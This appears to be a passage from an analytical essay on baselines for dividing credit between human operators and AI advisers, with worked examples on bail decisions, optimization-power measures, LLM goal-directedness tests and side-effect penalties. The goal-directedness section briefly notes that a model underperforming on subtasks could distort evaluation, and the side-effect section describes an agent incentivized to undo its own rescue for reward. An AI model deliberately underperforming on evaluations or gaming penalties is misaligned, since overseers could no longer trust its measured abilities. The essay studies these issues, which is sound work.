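In all of these experiments the researchers knew the right answers, so they could score a recommendation that nobody followed. This usually isn't possible outside such tests. For example, when a judge sets cash bail for someone the AI recommended releasing, nobody finds out how that person would have behaved after an unconditional release. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, in which the decisions determine which outcomes can be observed.

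This baseline is especially awkward to use because the operator's credit comes entirely from overrides. In an override, nobody carries out the AI's recommendation, so its outcome is not observed.

For this reason, claims about how well people override algorithms deserve some suspicion. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) argues that American judges often depart from algorithmic advice, typically for the worse, and cites judges who raise detention rates by overriding recommendations to release. The higher rates show that the judges changed the outcomes, but whether they also made more mistakes depends on how many of the detained would have offended if released, which the records don't show. Judges probably also differ from one another. *Man and machine* (2026), a review, describes a study of 62 judges in which some outperformed the algorithm, apparently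 because they made better use of information it did not have.

### What an experiment can still establish

The law often requires a human decision, which rules out the obvious remedy of letting the AI decide some cases alone. Ben-Michael and colleagues show how much one can still learn by randomising only whether the judge sees the AI's recommendation. The AI produces a recommendation for every case, including those where the judge doesn't see it.

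They count two kinds of error. A false negative, weighted 1, is the release of someone who then misbehaves, for instance by missing a court date. A false positive, weighted ℓ, is cash bail for someone who would have behaved if released. The following invented numbers describe two randomly formed groups of 100 arrestees. In each group the AI recommends release for 60 people and bail for 40.

| Group | AI's recommendation | Released and behaved | Released and misbehaved | Given bail |
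|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge does not see it | Release (60) | 36 | 14 | 10 |
| Judge does not see it | Bail (40) | 13 | 7 | 20 |
| Judge sees it | Release (60) | 41 | 11 | 8 |
| Judge sees it | Bail (40) | 10 | 5 | 25 |

We can calculate exactly how showing the recommendation changes the number of errors. False negatives fall from 21 to 16. We can't count the false positives (unnecessary bail) in either group, but because the groups were formed at random, both contain the same number of people who would behave if released, apart from chance differences. Each of these people is either released, and counted, or given unnecessary bail. The judge released 49 of them without the recommendation and 51 with it, so unnecessary bail must have fallen by 2, though we don't know from what number. If both kinds of error count equally, the AI's credit is 7 fewer errors per hundred cases.

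The change in total cost is the change in the number of people who were released and misbehaved, minus ℓ times the change in the number who were released and behaved. Both changes can be observed.

Errors under the unchecked AI are harder to estimate because no group had its cases decided that way. When the judge who sees the recommendation agrees with it, she and the AI make the same errors, so those cases don't affect the comparison. In 15 cases the AI recommended bail but she released the person, so we know that 10 behaved and 5 did not. She made 5 errors by releasing those who did not behave, and the AI would have made 10 by requiring bail for those who did, which is 5 more errors than she made.

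That leaves the 8 people she gave bail when the AI recommended release. If all 8 would have misbehaved if released, the AI would have made 8 more errors than she did. If all 8 would have behaved, it would have made 8 fewer. With the 5 added, the unchecked AI would have made between 3 fewer errors and 13 more, so we can't tell whether the judge's check helped.

Data from the other group narrow this range. Among its 60 people with release recommendations, 14 misbehaved after release, so the judge's own 60 must also contain at least 14 who would misbehave. She released only 11 such people, so at least 3 of her 8 bail decisions were right. The AI's disadvantage is now between 3 and 13 errors, and the judge's credit is positive, though its size remains uncertain. Randomising the advice thus helps to evaluate carrying out the AI's recommendations unchecked, which the experiment never tried.

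The width of the range is (1 + ℓ) times the share of cases in which the AI recommends release and neither group reveals how the person would behave. Here that is 2 × 5 = 10 errors per hundred. More agreement between the judge and the AI generally narrows the range, because fewer outcomes are missing. Disagreement widens it only when the judge sets bail against the AI's advice, not when the judge releases someone against it. If this judge had released all 60, the comparison would have been exact.

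The calculation needs only a recommendation for each case, so it works for any AI whose output can be computed afterwards, including one the judge never saw. Ben-Michael and colleagues developed the method for a bail trial, where the bounds were narrow enough to favour the judges on some outcomes. However, the method scores every decision by what would happen on release, so bail counts as correct for someone who would have misbehaved even with bail.

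Ben-Michael and colleagues also use the bounds to decide when a human should follow the AI. Under their rule, the human follows the AI in a type of case only if the AI would do better than the human alone under the worst assumption about the missing outcomes. This cautious rule favours the existing decision-maker. A judge who often sets bail when the AI recommends release leaves many outcomes unseen, so the AI does badly under the worst assumption and she keeps the decision, whether or not her overrides were good.

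## Comparing with random action

A random baseline removes both parties' judgement, whereas the human-alone and unchecked-AI baselines each keep one party's. It measures how far the result lies from what chance would have produced, which makes it attractive for questions about steering. Researchers usually express this distance in bits, where one bit is a halving of the possibilities.

### Counting in bits

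Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, proposed a way to say how strongly a mind or any other process pushes the world towards what it prefers. Rank all possible outcomes by preference, count those at least as good as the one reached, and divide by the total. The optimization power is

OP = −log₂(share of outcomes at least as good as the one reached).

The second best of eight outcomes scores −log₂(2/8) = 2 bits, and the best scores 3 bits. Counting outcomes is misleading if some are more likely than others, so *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel, 2023) replaces the share of outcomes that are at least as good with the probability of doing at least as well by default. A score of 2 bits then means that this probability was one in four.

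Each of the hundred patients has ten possible treatments, of which one works. A cure therefore scores log₂ 10 ≈ 3.32 bits. A failure scores zero, because every treatment does at least that well.

Optimization power scores outcomes. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, instead score a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is the improvement in predicting the actions when one assumes that they serve a certain goal rather than that they are uniformly random. For each level of success at the goal, they construct the most random policy that reaches it. They then take whichever of these policies best predicts the real behaviour. For a single decision D among n options, the score is

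MEG = average of [log π′(D) − log(1/n)],

where π′ is the best-predicting policy and the average runs over what the agent actually does.

MacDermott and colleagues give the example of a mouse with cheese on its left or right. If the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best prediction is also 80%, and the average natural logarithm of the predicted probability is −0.50. A coin flip gives −0.69, so the mouse scores 0.19, or 0.28 bits. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, or one bit, and so does a mouse that always runs away from it, because that behaviour is just as unlikely to be an accident. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could make the score negative in such cases. Otherwise, an adviser that was reliably wrong could score as high as one that was reliably right.

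Here are both measures for the hundred patients, per patient and in bits.

| Who chooses the treatment | Recoveries | Average optimization power | MEG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 10 | 0.33 | 0 |
| The operator alone | 60 | 1.99 | 1.08 |
| The AI, unchecked | 80 | 2.66 | 1.97 |
| Operator and AI together | 90 | 2.99 | 2.54 |

Random treatment has a positive average optimization power, 0.33 bits, because chance successes add bits and failures don't subtract any. Once we subtract this baseline, optimization power is proportional to the number of extra recoveries. MEG is not. Measured by MEG, the AI adds 1.45 bits to the operator and the operator adds 0.57 bits to the AI, a ratio of about 2.5 to 1, whereas the ratio in recoveries is 3 to 1.

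Success on an easy task earns little credit when the baseline is random action. MacDermott and colleagues tested their measure on a small grid in which an agent has to reach a goal square without falling off a cliff. When they enlarged the goal from one square to four, the best policy remained the best, but its score fell because more policies now did well. Likewise, an operator and an AI who handle an easy case perfectly do little better than random action would have.

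### From random performance to full capability

A low score against chance can mean that an agent lacks ability or that it isn't trying. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate the two with

GD = (actual performance − random performance) ÷ (performance with full use of capability − random performance).

A score of 0 is no better than chance, and 1 means that the model uses all the relevant ability it has.

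The test used simulated blocks between 5 and 10 cm high. In one task, the model could measure each block as often as it liked, with some error each time, and had to build the tallest possible tower from two of them. On average, two blocks drawn at random from five make a 15 cm tower, and the tallest two make a 17.5 cm tower. If a model's estimates are good enough to build a 17 cm tower but it builds a 16.5 cm one, it gains 1.5 cm over random choice out of a possible 2 cm, so its score is 1.5 ÷ 2 = 0.75.

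Everitt and colleagues tested what a model was capable of by giving it each part of a task separately, such as estimating the height of one block. They then simulated how well it would do on the whole task if it performed each part as well as it had separately. They tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in the spring of 2025. Most did not fully use their capabilities, especially when they had to gather information. Every model measured blocks less often when measuring was the first step of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and continued without taking any more.

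The models ranked in roughly the same order across four tasks, but that order differed from their ranking by performance. GPT-4o built a specified arrangement almost perfectly when that was all it had to do, but did no better than the others when it also had to plan the arrangement. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped somewhat but didn't close the gap.

This scale is better for measuring effort than for assigning credit. An adviser that is right for 20 of the hundred patients and could do no better scores 1. Another that is right for 80 but could have managed 95 scores (80 − 10) ÷ (95 − 10) = 0.82, though a hospital would still prefer the second adviser. The method also assumes that a model performs as well as it can on the small tasks, so a model that underperformed on those too would look more goal-directed than it is.

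Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, likewise warn that repeated failure may reflect a lack of ability rather than a lack of purpose. They had a language model, GPT-OSS-20B, navigate small mazes, and they also decoded a rough map of the maze from the model's internal activity. In one version, two routes to the goal were equally short, and one had a useless key on it. The model picked up the key in 67% of runs.

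Optimization power does not measure that preference if the ranking covers only how quickly one reaches the goal, because both routes rank equally. The same would be true of an AI adviser that consistently recommended one of two equally good drugs. It could steer a great deal, by deciding which drug thousands of patients take, and still have zero bits of optimization power.

### Shortlists and questions

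Bits are convenient for dividing credit because the bits from successive steps add up. Suppose an AI adviser narrows 1,024 options to a shortlist of 4, and the operator picks one. The AI has reduced the options by a factor of 256, which is 8 bits. The operator has reduced them by a factor of 4, which is 2 bits, so by this count the AI steered more.

But there were 1,024 options only because the operator had asked a particular question. Suppose about a million options (2²⁰) were open to her before she asked it. Her question then removed all but 1,024, which adds 10 bits to her share. She now has 12 bits to the AI's 8, so the larger share of the credit moves from the AI to her, although neither has done anything different.

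The arithmetic doesn't determine where to start counting. One could go back further, to the people who built the AI. Yudkowsky makes a similar point about the chess computer Deep Blue. Its programmers solved their problem once, by writing the program, but the program has to search for good moves in every game.

The 2 bits for the final pick also measure steering rather than improvement, because the operator narrows four options to one whichever she picks. If the shortlist contains the four best options, a random pick from it averages 8.85 bits of optimization power. Picking the best one gives 10 bits, so her good judgement adds only 1.15. Picking the worst gives 8 bits, which is 0.85 below the random average.

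For written text, one can estimate the size of the first cut. Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Human Contribution in AI-Assisted Content Generation*, define the human's share of a text y, which an AI wrote in response to a prompt x, as

φ = [I(y) − I(y|x)] ÷ I(y).

I(y) is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model would write y with no prompt, and I(y|x) is the same quantity given the prompt x. The baseline is therefore the model's own unprompted writing rather than random letters, which would make almost any English text look like an enormous achievement.

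Xie and colleagues tried the measure on poems, news articles and the abstracts of papers and patents. The human share was highest when the prompt contained a full draft for the AI to polish, lower when it contained a summary, and lower still when it contained only a title. They also asked people which text had more human input in each of 1,500 pairs with clearly different scores. People agreed with the measure about 96% of the time.

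The measure misassigns credit when the AI is predictable. If a model always gives the same answer to a question, then I(y|x) is zero and φ is 1, so the human gets all the credit even if the AI found the answer alone. The AI gets credit only for the randomness in its output. This is tolerable for poems, since many poems could fit the same title, but it is a poor way to score diagnoses, since a good adviser should respond to the same symptoms in the same way every time.

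### What a yes/no check can change

Many operators never choose from a shortlist. They see one recommendation at a time and approve or reject it. Let Q(x) be the probability that a recommendation leads to outcome x, a(x) the probability that the operator approves a recommendation of that kind, and p the overall share she approves. If the AI replaces each rejected recommendation with a fresh draw from the same distribution until one passes, the final probability of x is

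R(x) = Q(x)·a(x) ÷ p.

Since a(x) is at most 1, R(x) is at most Q(x)/p, so no outcome can become more than 1/p times as likely as before. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, the usual measure of how far one distribution has moved from another, is here the average of log₂(R/Q) over the final outcomes, so it is at most log₂(1/p). An operator who approves 90% of recommendations shifts the outcomes by at most 0.15 bits. One who rejects half of them shifts the outcomes by at most 1 bit, less than the 2 bits for choosing from a shortlist of four.

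The limit depends on how rejected recommendations are redrawn. If the AI learns from each rejection, the operator can steer much further, just as twenty yes/no answers can single out one object in a million. If she replaces rejected recommendations with her own decisions, she can bring about outcomes that the AI would never have produced, and the limit doesn't apply.

A check worth only 0.15 bits can still be valuable. Suppose a tenth of the AI's recommendations would each lose 1,000 and the rest would each gain 10. Without a check, the average is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 1,000 = −91. If the operator rejects exactly the bad tenth, the average rises to 10, a gain of 101 per case.

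A check can do far more to prevent bad outcomes than to produce good ones. If one recommendation in a hundred is brilliant, a check that passes 90% of them can raise the rate to at most 1.11 in a hundred among those it passes. If one in a hundred is disastrous, the same check can eliminate the disasters entirely. Cutting 1,024 options to 4 gives the AI 8 bits, but those bits would be worth almost nothing if all 1,024 options were about equally good.

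### Random advice and random acceptance

If the operator in that example had rejected a tenth of the recommendations at random, the average would have stayed at −91. All of her credit comes from knowing which tenth to reject. One can measure that knowledge by keeping the AI's real advice and choosing at random when to accept it.

We can do this calculation for the skin study by Chanda and colleagues, described earlier. In 171 cases, CORA's answer was right and the physician's first answer was wrong. In 48 cases, the reverse was true. The physicians ended up with the right answer in 110 of the 171, and gave up their own right answer in 17 of the 48. If we assume that those 17 switched to CORA's answer, they accepted it in 127 of the 219 cases, or 58%.

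Accepting CORA's answer at random 58% of the time, and otherwise keeping the physician's first answer, would have produced about 592 right answers in the whole study. The physicians got 608, about 16 more than random acceptance but 36 fewer than accepting every answer. They could tell good advice from bad to some extent, but they rejected too much advice, given how often CORA was right.

Giving random advice to a real operator tests whether the content of the AI's advice matters, much as a placebo does for a drug. But the AI's credit then depends on how readily the operator follows random advice. Suppose the operator, who cures 60 patients alone, follows a random recommendation for one patient in ten. She then cures 55, as in the earlier example, and the AI's credit is 90 − 55 = 35. If she trusts the advice more and follows it for half of her patients, she cures only 35 and the AI's credit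 rises to 55. The AI's real advice and the joint result are the same in both cases, so the extra 20 come from her greater trust in random advice.

If the human were told that the advice is random, she would presumably ignore it, and the comparison would become the human-alone baseline again. Random advice can help show whether people respond to what an adviser recommends or merely to having one. A hospital deciding whether to buy the AI has little reason to use this baseline, because its alternative is to have no AI.

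### Where the options come from

The most obvious objection to a random baseline is that the set of options is arbitrary. For example, suppose a program whose goal is to print the smallest non-negative number it can prints 0. This scores 33 bits if the printer allows numbers of up to ten digits, and 66 bits if it allows twenty. Similarly, adding 1,024 absurd treatments to the list in the shortlist example would give the AI a ninth bit for leaving them out.

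Bits are safer for comparing advisers on one task than for dividing the credit for a single outcome. If two advisers work from the same original list, adding absurd options to it raises both scores by the same amount, so the difference between them stays the same. But when the list is padded this way, the operator's share of the total credit falls, even though she still gets 2 bits for choosing among four options.

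One can also weight the options by how likely people are to think of them. Yudkowsky observes that obvious solutions hardly impress us, because we take a basic level of intelligence for granted. If half of all doctors would choose a treatment without much thought, a reasonable baseline gives it a probability of one half, so choosing it scores at most 1 bit. This is more sensible than treating every drug in the pharmacy as equally likely, but it brings human judgement back into the baseline. If all the probability is on existing practice, the baseline is no longer random.

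A commenter on the post by MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel argues that finding the right default distribution is the entire problem. Getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert, and a sensible measure should reflect this, but building that into the probabilities requires already knowing how hard the task is. The objection seems right, though it is less serious for a comparison between two arrangements in the same hospital than for a universal scale of optimization.

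Abram Demski, who works on the theory of AI alignment, has a different worry, which is that the random baseline requires you to forget that an agent is competent while keeping everything else you know about the world. He doubts that there is a general recipe for doing so. Suppose a friend is driving you to the airport in a city you don't know. You can't predict her turns, but you expect to arrive. To measure her optimization power, you would compare her with a driver who turns at random at every junction. To imagine that driver, you have to set aside your belief that your friend knows the way, because with that belief you would still expect to arrive if she turned left instead of right.

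A researcher can easily replace an AI adviser's on-screen recommendation with a random one. Removing the judgement that has already shaped everything else is harder. If experienced doctors drew up the list of ten treatments, a random draw from the list benefits from their knowledge. Some of the 10 recoveries attributed to chance are then due to that knowledge, and if the operator was one of those doctors, the baseline hides part of her contribution.

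Demski's own proposal avoids random action. Roughly, an observer recognises someone as an agent pursuing a goal if, on learning that person's choice, the observer would make the same choice in pursuit of that goal. This test relies only on what the observer actually believes. It also fits the operator's position, since she has to decide whether to adopt the AI's choice as her own. But the basic test gives only a yes or a no, so it can't divide credit without another rule.

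Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively. In one example, a mouse ends up in a black hole whichever way it moves. Random and optimal behaviour are then identical, and whether the mouse counts as pursuing the black hole depends on how one sets up the model. They also point out that MEG assumes a single agent whose utility doesn't depend on other agents' decisions. If two mice compete for the cheese, each has to guess what the other will do, and the calculation quickly becomes intractable.

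An operator and an AI adviser are more like the two mice than the single mouse. The operator words her question according to what she expects the AI to do with it, and the AI may adapt its answer to her. One can still treat the pair as a single agent and compare its decisions with chance, as the table above does, but this comparison doesn't show how much credit each should get for the result when each is reacting to the other.

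### Back to expected utility

Bits can be a very poor measure of value, as the yes/no check shows, so one might look for a better measure that takes account of how good the outcomes are. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel tried to find one. They started from a default distribution of outcomes, the distribution after someone acts, and a utility function, which assigns each outcome a number for how desirable it is.

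The requirements seem natural. The measure should change smoothly. It should not depend on the unit or zero point of the utility scale, which are arbitrary. It should be zero when the action leaves expected utility unchanged, and higher for an action with higher expected utility. Finally, the score for tossing a coin between two actions should be the average of their scores.

Yudkowsky's measure fails several of these tests. For example, if three outcomes with utilities 0, 3 and 4 are equally likely by default, an action that guarantees the 3 scores 0.58 bits. An action that gives an even chance of 0 or 4 scores 0.79 bits, although its expected utility is only 2.

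MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel proved that any measure meeting all the requirements is just expected utility with its zero at the default and some choice of unit. A simple example is

(expected utility after the action − expected utility by default) ÷ (utility of outcome 1 − utility of outcome 2),

where outcomes 1 and 2 are any two fixed outcomes that set the unit. They had hoped for something as new and useful as Claude Shannon's measure of information, and they regard the result as fairly strong evidence against finding it this way. It isn't conclusive, because a clever choice of unit might still turn out to be interesting.

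The result is less disappointing for dividing credit, because anyone who accepts these requirements gets the subtraction used throughout, v(HA) − v0, in different units. Converting the pair's 80 extra recoveries into bits adds no information about who deserves credit for them.

The mathematician Scott Garrabrant suggested dropping the last requirement, about coin tosses. His measure is the size of the smallest change to the default distribution that would have produced an equally good result. Changes that don't improve the result earn no credit, so an operator who picks among four equally good treatments scores zero. He again measures the size of a change with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, but averages over the default outcomes instead of the final ones.

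That reversal makes a great difference to the operator who screens out losses of 1,000. If the AI's unchecked recommendations are the default, Garrabrant's measure gives the following results.

| Share of bad recommendations she catches | Average value per case | Garrabrant's measure |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | −1.1 | 0.20 bits |
| 99% | 8.9 | 0.51 bits |
| 99.9% | 9.9 | 0.84 bits |
| 100% | 10 | infinite |

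The perfect check now has an infinite score, though it moved the outcomes by only 0.15 bits on the earlier calculation. Going from 99.9% to 100% raises the average value by about 0.1.

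## Comparing with the status-quo default

A hospital that lost both its operator and its AI adviser would probably give everyone the routine treatment rather than choose treatments at random. The routine treatment cures 50 of the hundred patients, which gives the pair a credit of 40. But "default" can mean at least four things: the world left as it was, inaction from the start, inaction from the latest step, and existing practice. These can give very different values of v0.

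### Four defaults for one vase

Researchers in AI safety had to separate these meanings when they tried to build agents that avoid needless damage. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give an agent its reward for the task minus a penalty:

total reward = task reward − β × (distance of the actual state from the baseline state).

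The number β determines how much the penalty matters. A badly chosen baseline makes the agent behave strangely, in ways that show what counts as an effect under that baseline.

In one test, a vase travels along a conveyor belt and will break at the end unless a simulated robot takes it off. Suppose an intact vase is worth 100 and a broken one nothing, and that before the robot arrived, a worker at the end of the belt caught 95 of every 100 vases.

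| Default | The vase under this default | Credit for taking it off the belt |
|---|---|---|
| The world left as it was | Intact, as at the start (100) | 0 |
| Inaction from the start | Broken (0) | 100 |
| Inaction from the latest step | Broken, if the latest step was taking it off (0) | 100 for that step, then 0 for each step of leaving it alone |
| Existing practice | Usually caught by the worker (95 on average) | 5 |

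The starting state of the world is a poor default baseline wherever things change by themselves. Krakovna and colleagues show this with a sushi restaurant where a belt carries a dish to a hungry customer. Eating the sushi is irreversible, so an agent with this baseline has a reason to take the dish away first. If the same baseline were used to assign credit, a doctor would get credit for every cold that clears up by itself, and none for keeping a patient stable who would otherwise have deteriorated.

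The baseline of inaction from the start avoids this error, because the customer eats the sushi in the imagined world too. But the vase breaks in that world, so an agent that has rescued it can keep receiving penalties for the difference. The agent then has an incentive to put the vase back on the belt after collecting its reward.

Inaction can also be dangerous. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, give the example of an AI that takes over a moving car on a highway, where doing nothing would probably cause a crash. Even a mediocre driver would get a lot of credit compared with that default. Lindner and colleagues also point out that small actions in chaotic environments change almost everything later on, so a comparison with inaction includes many differences that nobody cares about.

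If the inaction starts from the latest step, the baseline compares each action with doing nothing at that step. The agent then has no reason to put the vase back, since leaving it alone counts as no change. To catch delayed effects, Krakovna and colleagues take the state after the action and the state after doing nothing, and compare how the future would unfold from each if the agent did nothing more. Otherwise, putting a vase on the belt would look harmless because the vase is still intact a moment later.

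Lindner and colleagues describe a case that this penalty handles badly. An agent opens the front door to go shopping, and the wind will knock over a vase unless the agent closes the door behind it. The agent is penalized for the future broken vase when it opens the door, and closing the door does not remove the penalty. Credit doesn't have this problem because it can be positive or negative. The agent gets −100 for opening the door and +100 for closing it.

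In general, let W_t be the value that results if the agent acts as it did up to step t and does nothing afterwards. The credit for step t is W_t − W_{t−1}, and the credits for all T steps add up to W_T − W_0. This is the same total credit as when the default is inaction from the start, so the step-by-step default changes only how credit is divided among the steps, unlike with penalties.

Existing practice is the natural baseline where doing nothing would be reckless. Lindner and colleagues suggest that experts could design a policy known to be safe and use that as the baseline, though they warn that this takes time and isn't always feasible. When existing practice is bad, the robot gets more credit for the same performance. If the worker had caught only 20 vases in a hundred, the robot's credit would be 80 instead of 5.

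After choosing a baseline, one must also decide how to measure the distance from it. A measure based only on whether the agent can still get back to the baseline gives the same penalty for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred. Krakovna and colleagues instead propose "relative reachability", which measures how many possible states have become harder to reach and ignores any that have become easier to reach. They also discuss a measure that counts gains and losses alike, which makes it closer to measuring how much the agent steers events than how much credit it deserves.

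### The adviser's step and the operator's step

An adviser and an operator act in sequence, so the step-by-step version applies to them directly. Score the recommendation against the default, then the decision against the recommendation:

AI credit = v(A) − v0

operator credit = v(HA) − v(A).

For the hundred patients, the AI gets 80 − 50 = 30 and the operator gets 90 − 80 = 10, and the two always add up to the pair's credit of 40. The AI's credit against the human-alone baseline was also 30, but this is a coincidence. If the operator alone could cure 70 patients instead of 60, the AI's credit against that baseline would fall to 20, while its credit against the default would stay at 30.

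This calculation assumes that if the operator does nothing, the hospital carries out the recommendation. Many hospitals would require her signature first. If she does nothing there, the patient gets the routine treatment, so the recommendation alone changes nothing and the AI gets zero credit. The operator gets all 40, although every patient receives the same treatment under either rule. It seems more sensible to score the recommendation as if somebody had carried it out, whether or not the hospital requires a signature, but that is a choice of baseline and one has to state it.

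Scoring in steps also treats the default differently from every other option. For example, the routine treatment might be worth 6 for one patient, a better drug 9 and a harmful drug 2.

| AI recommends | Operator chooses | Result | AI's credit | Operator's credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine treatment | Routine treatment | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Harmful drug | Routine treatment | 6 | −4 | +4 |
| Better drug | Routine treatment | 6 | +3 | −3 |
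| Better drug | Better drug | 9 | +3 | 0 |

An adviser that endorses the default gets no credit, however much work it took to rule out the alternatives. This is sometimes unfair. If the operator would have given the harmful drug without the AI, the AI's advice to stay with the routine treatment was worth 4, but only the human-alone baseline would give it that credit.

The patient receives the routine treatment in three of the four rows, but the operator's credit is 0, +4 or −3 depending on what the AI proposed. An operator who restores the default gets credit only relative to the AI's proposal. If she works with a careless AI and cancels every bad suggestion, she can collect a lot of credit while the hospital does no better than it would have with the routine treatment. She deserves the credit in the sense that her check was needed, but the hospital needed it only because it had the AI.

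### The best fixed action

Decision theory offers a default that doesn't depend on what a hospital happens to do already. Imagine someone who knows how common each condition is but sees no information about the individual case. The best she can do is choose the single action with the highest average value and take it every time:

v0 = max over actions a of Σ P(θ) · u(a, θ).

Here θ is the patient's true condition, P(θ) is how common it is, and u(a, θ) is the value of action a for a patient with that condition. Information is valuable to the extent that it allows someone to do better than this. The value of a signal S, such as a test result or an AI's output, is

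value of S = (average value when one takes the best action for each signal) − v0.

If we treat both the human and the AI as signals, we can value the information each provides separately from how well anyone uses it. Suppose 30 patients in a group of 100 have an infection.

| AI's output | Doctor's impression | Infected | Not infected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infection | Infection | 18 | 2 |
| Infection | No infection | 6 | 8 |
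| No infection | Infection | 4 | 10 |
| No infection | No infection | 2 | 50 |

The next table shows the weighted total of errors for different uses of this information. An unnecessary treatment always has a weight of 1, and a missed infection has a weight of either 1 or 5.

| Information used | Cost if a missed infection costs 1 | Cost if a missed infection costs 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None (best fixed action) | 30, by treating nobody | 70, by treating everybody |
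| AI's output | 16 | 40 |
| Doctor's impression | 20 | 52 |
| Both, used as well as possible | 14 | 30 |
| Both, treating if either indicates infection | 22 | 30 |

If every error counts as a loss of 1, the AI's information is worth 14 and the doctor's is worth 10, but together they are worth only 16 because they overlap. The doctor's information therefore adds 2 to the AI's. If she treats everyone for whom either source indicates infection, she gains 8 of the available 16, so her way of combining the two sources loses half of the value.

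If a missed infection carries a loss of 5, treating everybody becomes the best fixed action. The AI's information is worth 30, the doctor's 18, and the two together 40. Her cautious rule is now the best possible one. She has the same information and makes the same decisions as before, but she goes from wasting half of the value to wasting none of it, purely because the losses have changed.

Researchers often can't observe a doctor's impression, so Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *The Value of Information in Human-AI Decision-Making*, treat the human's decisions as a signal. They calculate how much an ideal user of those decisions would gain from further information, such as the AI's output. A doctor who makes poor decisions may still turn out to know something the AI doesn't.

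However, the best fixed action is not fully neutral. It depends on the costs, as the example shows, and choosing it requires knowing how common the condition is. Where nobody has collected those statistics, nobody could follow this default.

### Harm and the right to set the default

The choice of a default matters most when something goes wrong. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, start from a common philosophical account on which an action harms someone if she would have been better off without it. They replace "without it" with a chosen default action:

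harm = average of max{0, U(default) − U(actual)}.

U is how well off the person is, and the average covers the outcomes the default might have led to for that person. Benefit has the same formula with the two terms swapped. On average, benefit minus harm equals the ordinary difference in expected value between the action and the default.

Their example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60 patients in a hundred and does nothing for the other 40, half of whom survive anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80 and kills 20, so 80 survive under either treatment. But if the default is no treatment, Treatment 1 harms nobody, whereas 10 of the 20 patients Treatment 2 kills would have survived without it.

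Richens and colleagues let the default vary because different questions call for different comparisons. One would naturally judge the harm done by a medicine against a placebo, and the harm done by a negligent doctor against standard clinical practice. An AI adviser that recommends no treatment for this disease causes no harm if the default is no treatment, but 30 deaths in a hundred if the default is Treatment 1.

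*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) uses a default utility instead of a default action. An action harms someone only if it causes an outcome that is worse for her than an alternative would have been and that also falls below the default. This helps distinguish harming people from failing to benefit them. If an adviser doesn't mention an expensive treatment that would have removed a faint scar, the patient is worse off than she might have been. Whether the adviser harmed her depends on whether having a faint scar falls below the default.

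One may object that this builds an unstated norm into a causal claim. Whether the adviser caused harm is supposed to be a fact, but the answer changes with what we think patients are owed. This is a fair objection to the bare statement "the AI harmed the patient", which doesn't specify the default.

Holland observed that every effect is relative to some alternative. Even if we use a norm to choose the default as that alternative, what would have happened under it is still a factual question.

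The choice of default can still change what people ought to do, because extra weight on harm favours whatever is already in place. Suppose we count each harmed patient as one extra death, and that a patient's response to one treatment is independent of her response to the other. With no treatment as the default, Treatment 1 scores 80 and Treatment 2 scores 80 − 10 = 70. If Treatment 2 is already standard practice, it scores 80, while Treatment 1 scores 80 − 16 = 64, because it would lose 16 of the 80 patients whom Treatment 2 would have cured.

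It matters who sets the default. A vendor benefits from a weak one because its product then earns more credit, and a hospital defending itself in court benefits from one that makes its conduct look normal. A hospital deciding what to buy can reasonably use its own current practice. For a public decision, such as whether a court should treat release without cash bail as its default, whoever has the authority to make the policy should choose. Whoever sets the default should do so before anyone sees the results.

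Existing practice also changes over time. Once every hospital uses an AI adviser, the adviser is part of the default. It then gets no credit when compared with that default, though it may be as useful as ever, and switching it off would count as harm.

### The CRISPR-like enzyme system

A dispute in the autumn of 2026 was largely about what would have happened anyway. On 23 September, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) announced that its Claude agents had "autonomously discovered" an enzyme system with "only high-level direction from our scientists". CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that was also first noticed as an odd DNA repeat, is now the basis of a gene-editing tool.

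Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026) describes the search, in which about 950 agents worked for 21 hours. They started from over 200,000 reverse transcriptases (enzymes that copy RNA into DNA), narrowed them to 3,500 candidates and wrote reports on 20. One system, which Anthropic named ART, combines an enzyme already known from earlier studies with a partner gene and a long array of DNA repeats. Human scientists then found in the laboratory that the array is copied into short RNA molecules when a virus carrying it infects bacteria, but nobody yet knows what ART does.

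*Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (Hunt, 2026) reports that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did his doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, told CNN the discovery was "essentially the same finding" as his own unpublished work. In *Un biólogo español también sospecha que la IA le ha robado* (Martínez Ron, 2026), Mestre says he described the system in 2022 and shared the data with Claude. He kept dissertation drafts and analyses on a private Claude account, but he doesn't allege that Anthropic deliberately took them and says he can't show that it did. He thinks it more plausible that the search relied on more prior knowledge and human direction than "autonomous discovery" implies.

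Anthropic maintains that Claude appears to be the first to have noticed the array and the partner protein. The company responded to the suspicion about Mestre's conversations by saying that it had not trained Claude on user transcripts and that its biology team cannot access them, according to the New York Times article that The Irish Times republished as *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). Outsiders can't yet compare the two findings because Mestre's work is unpublished.

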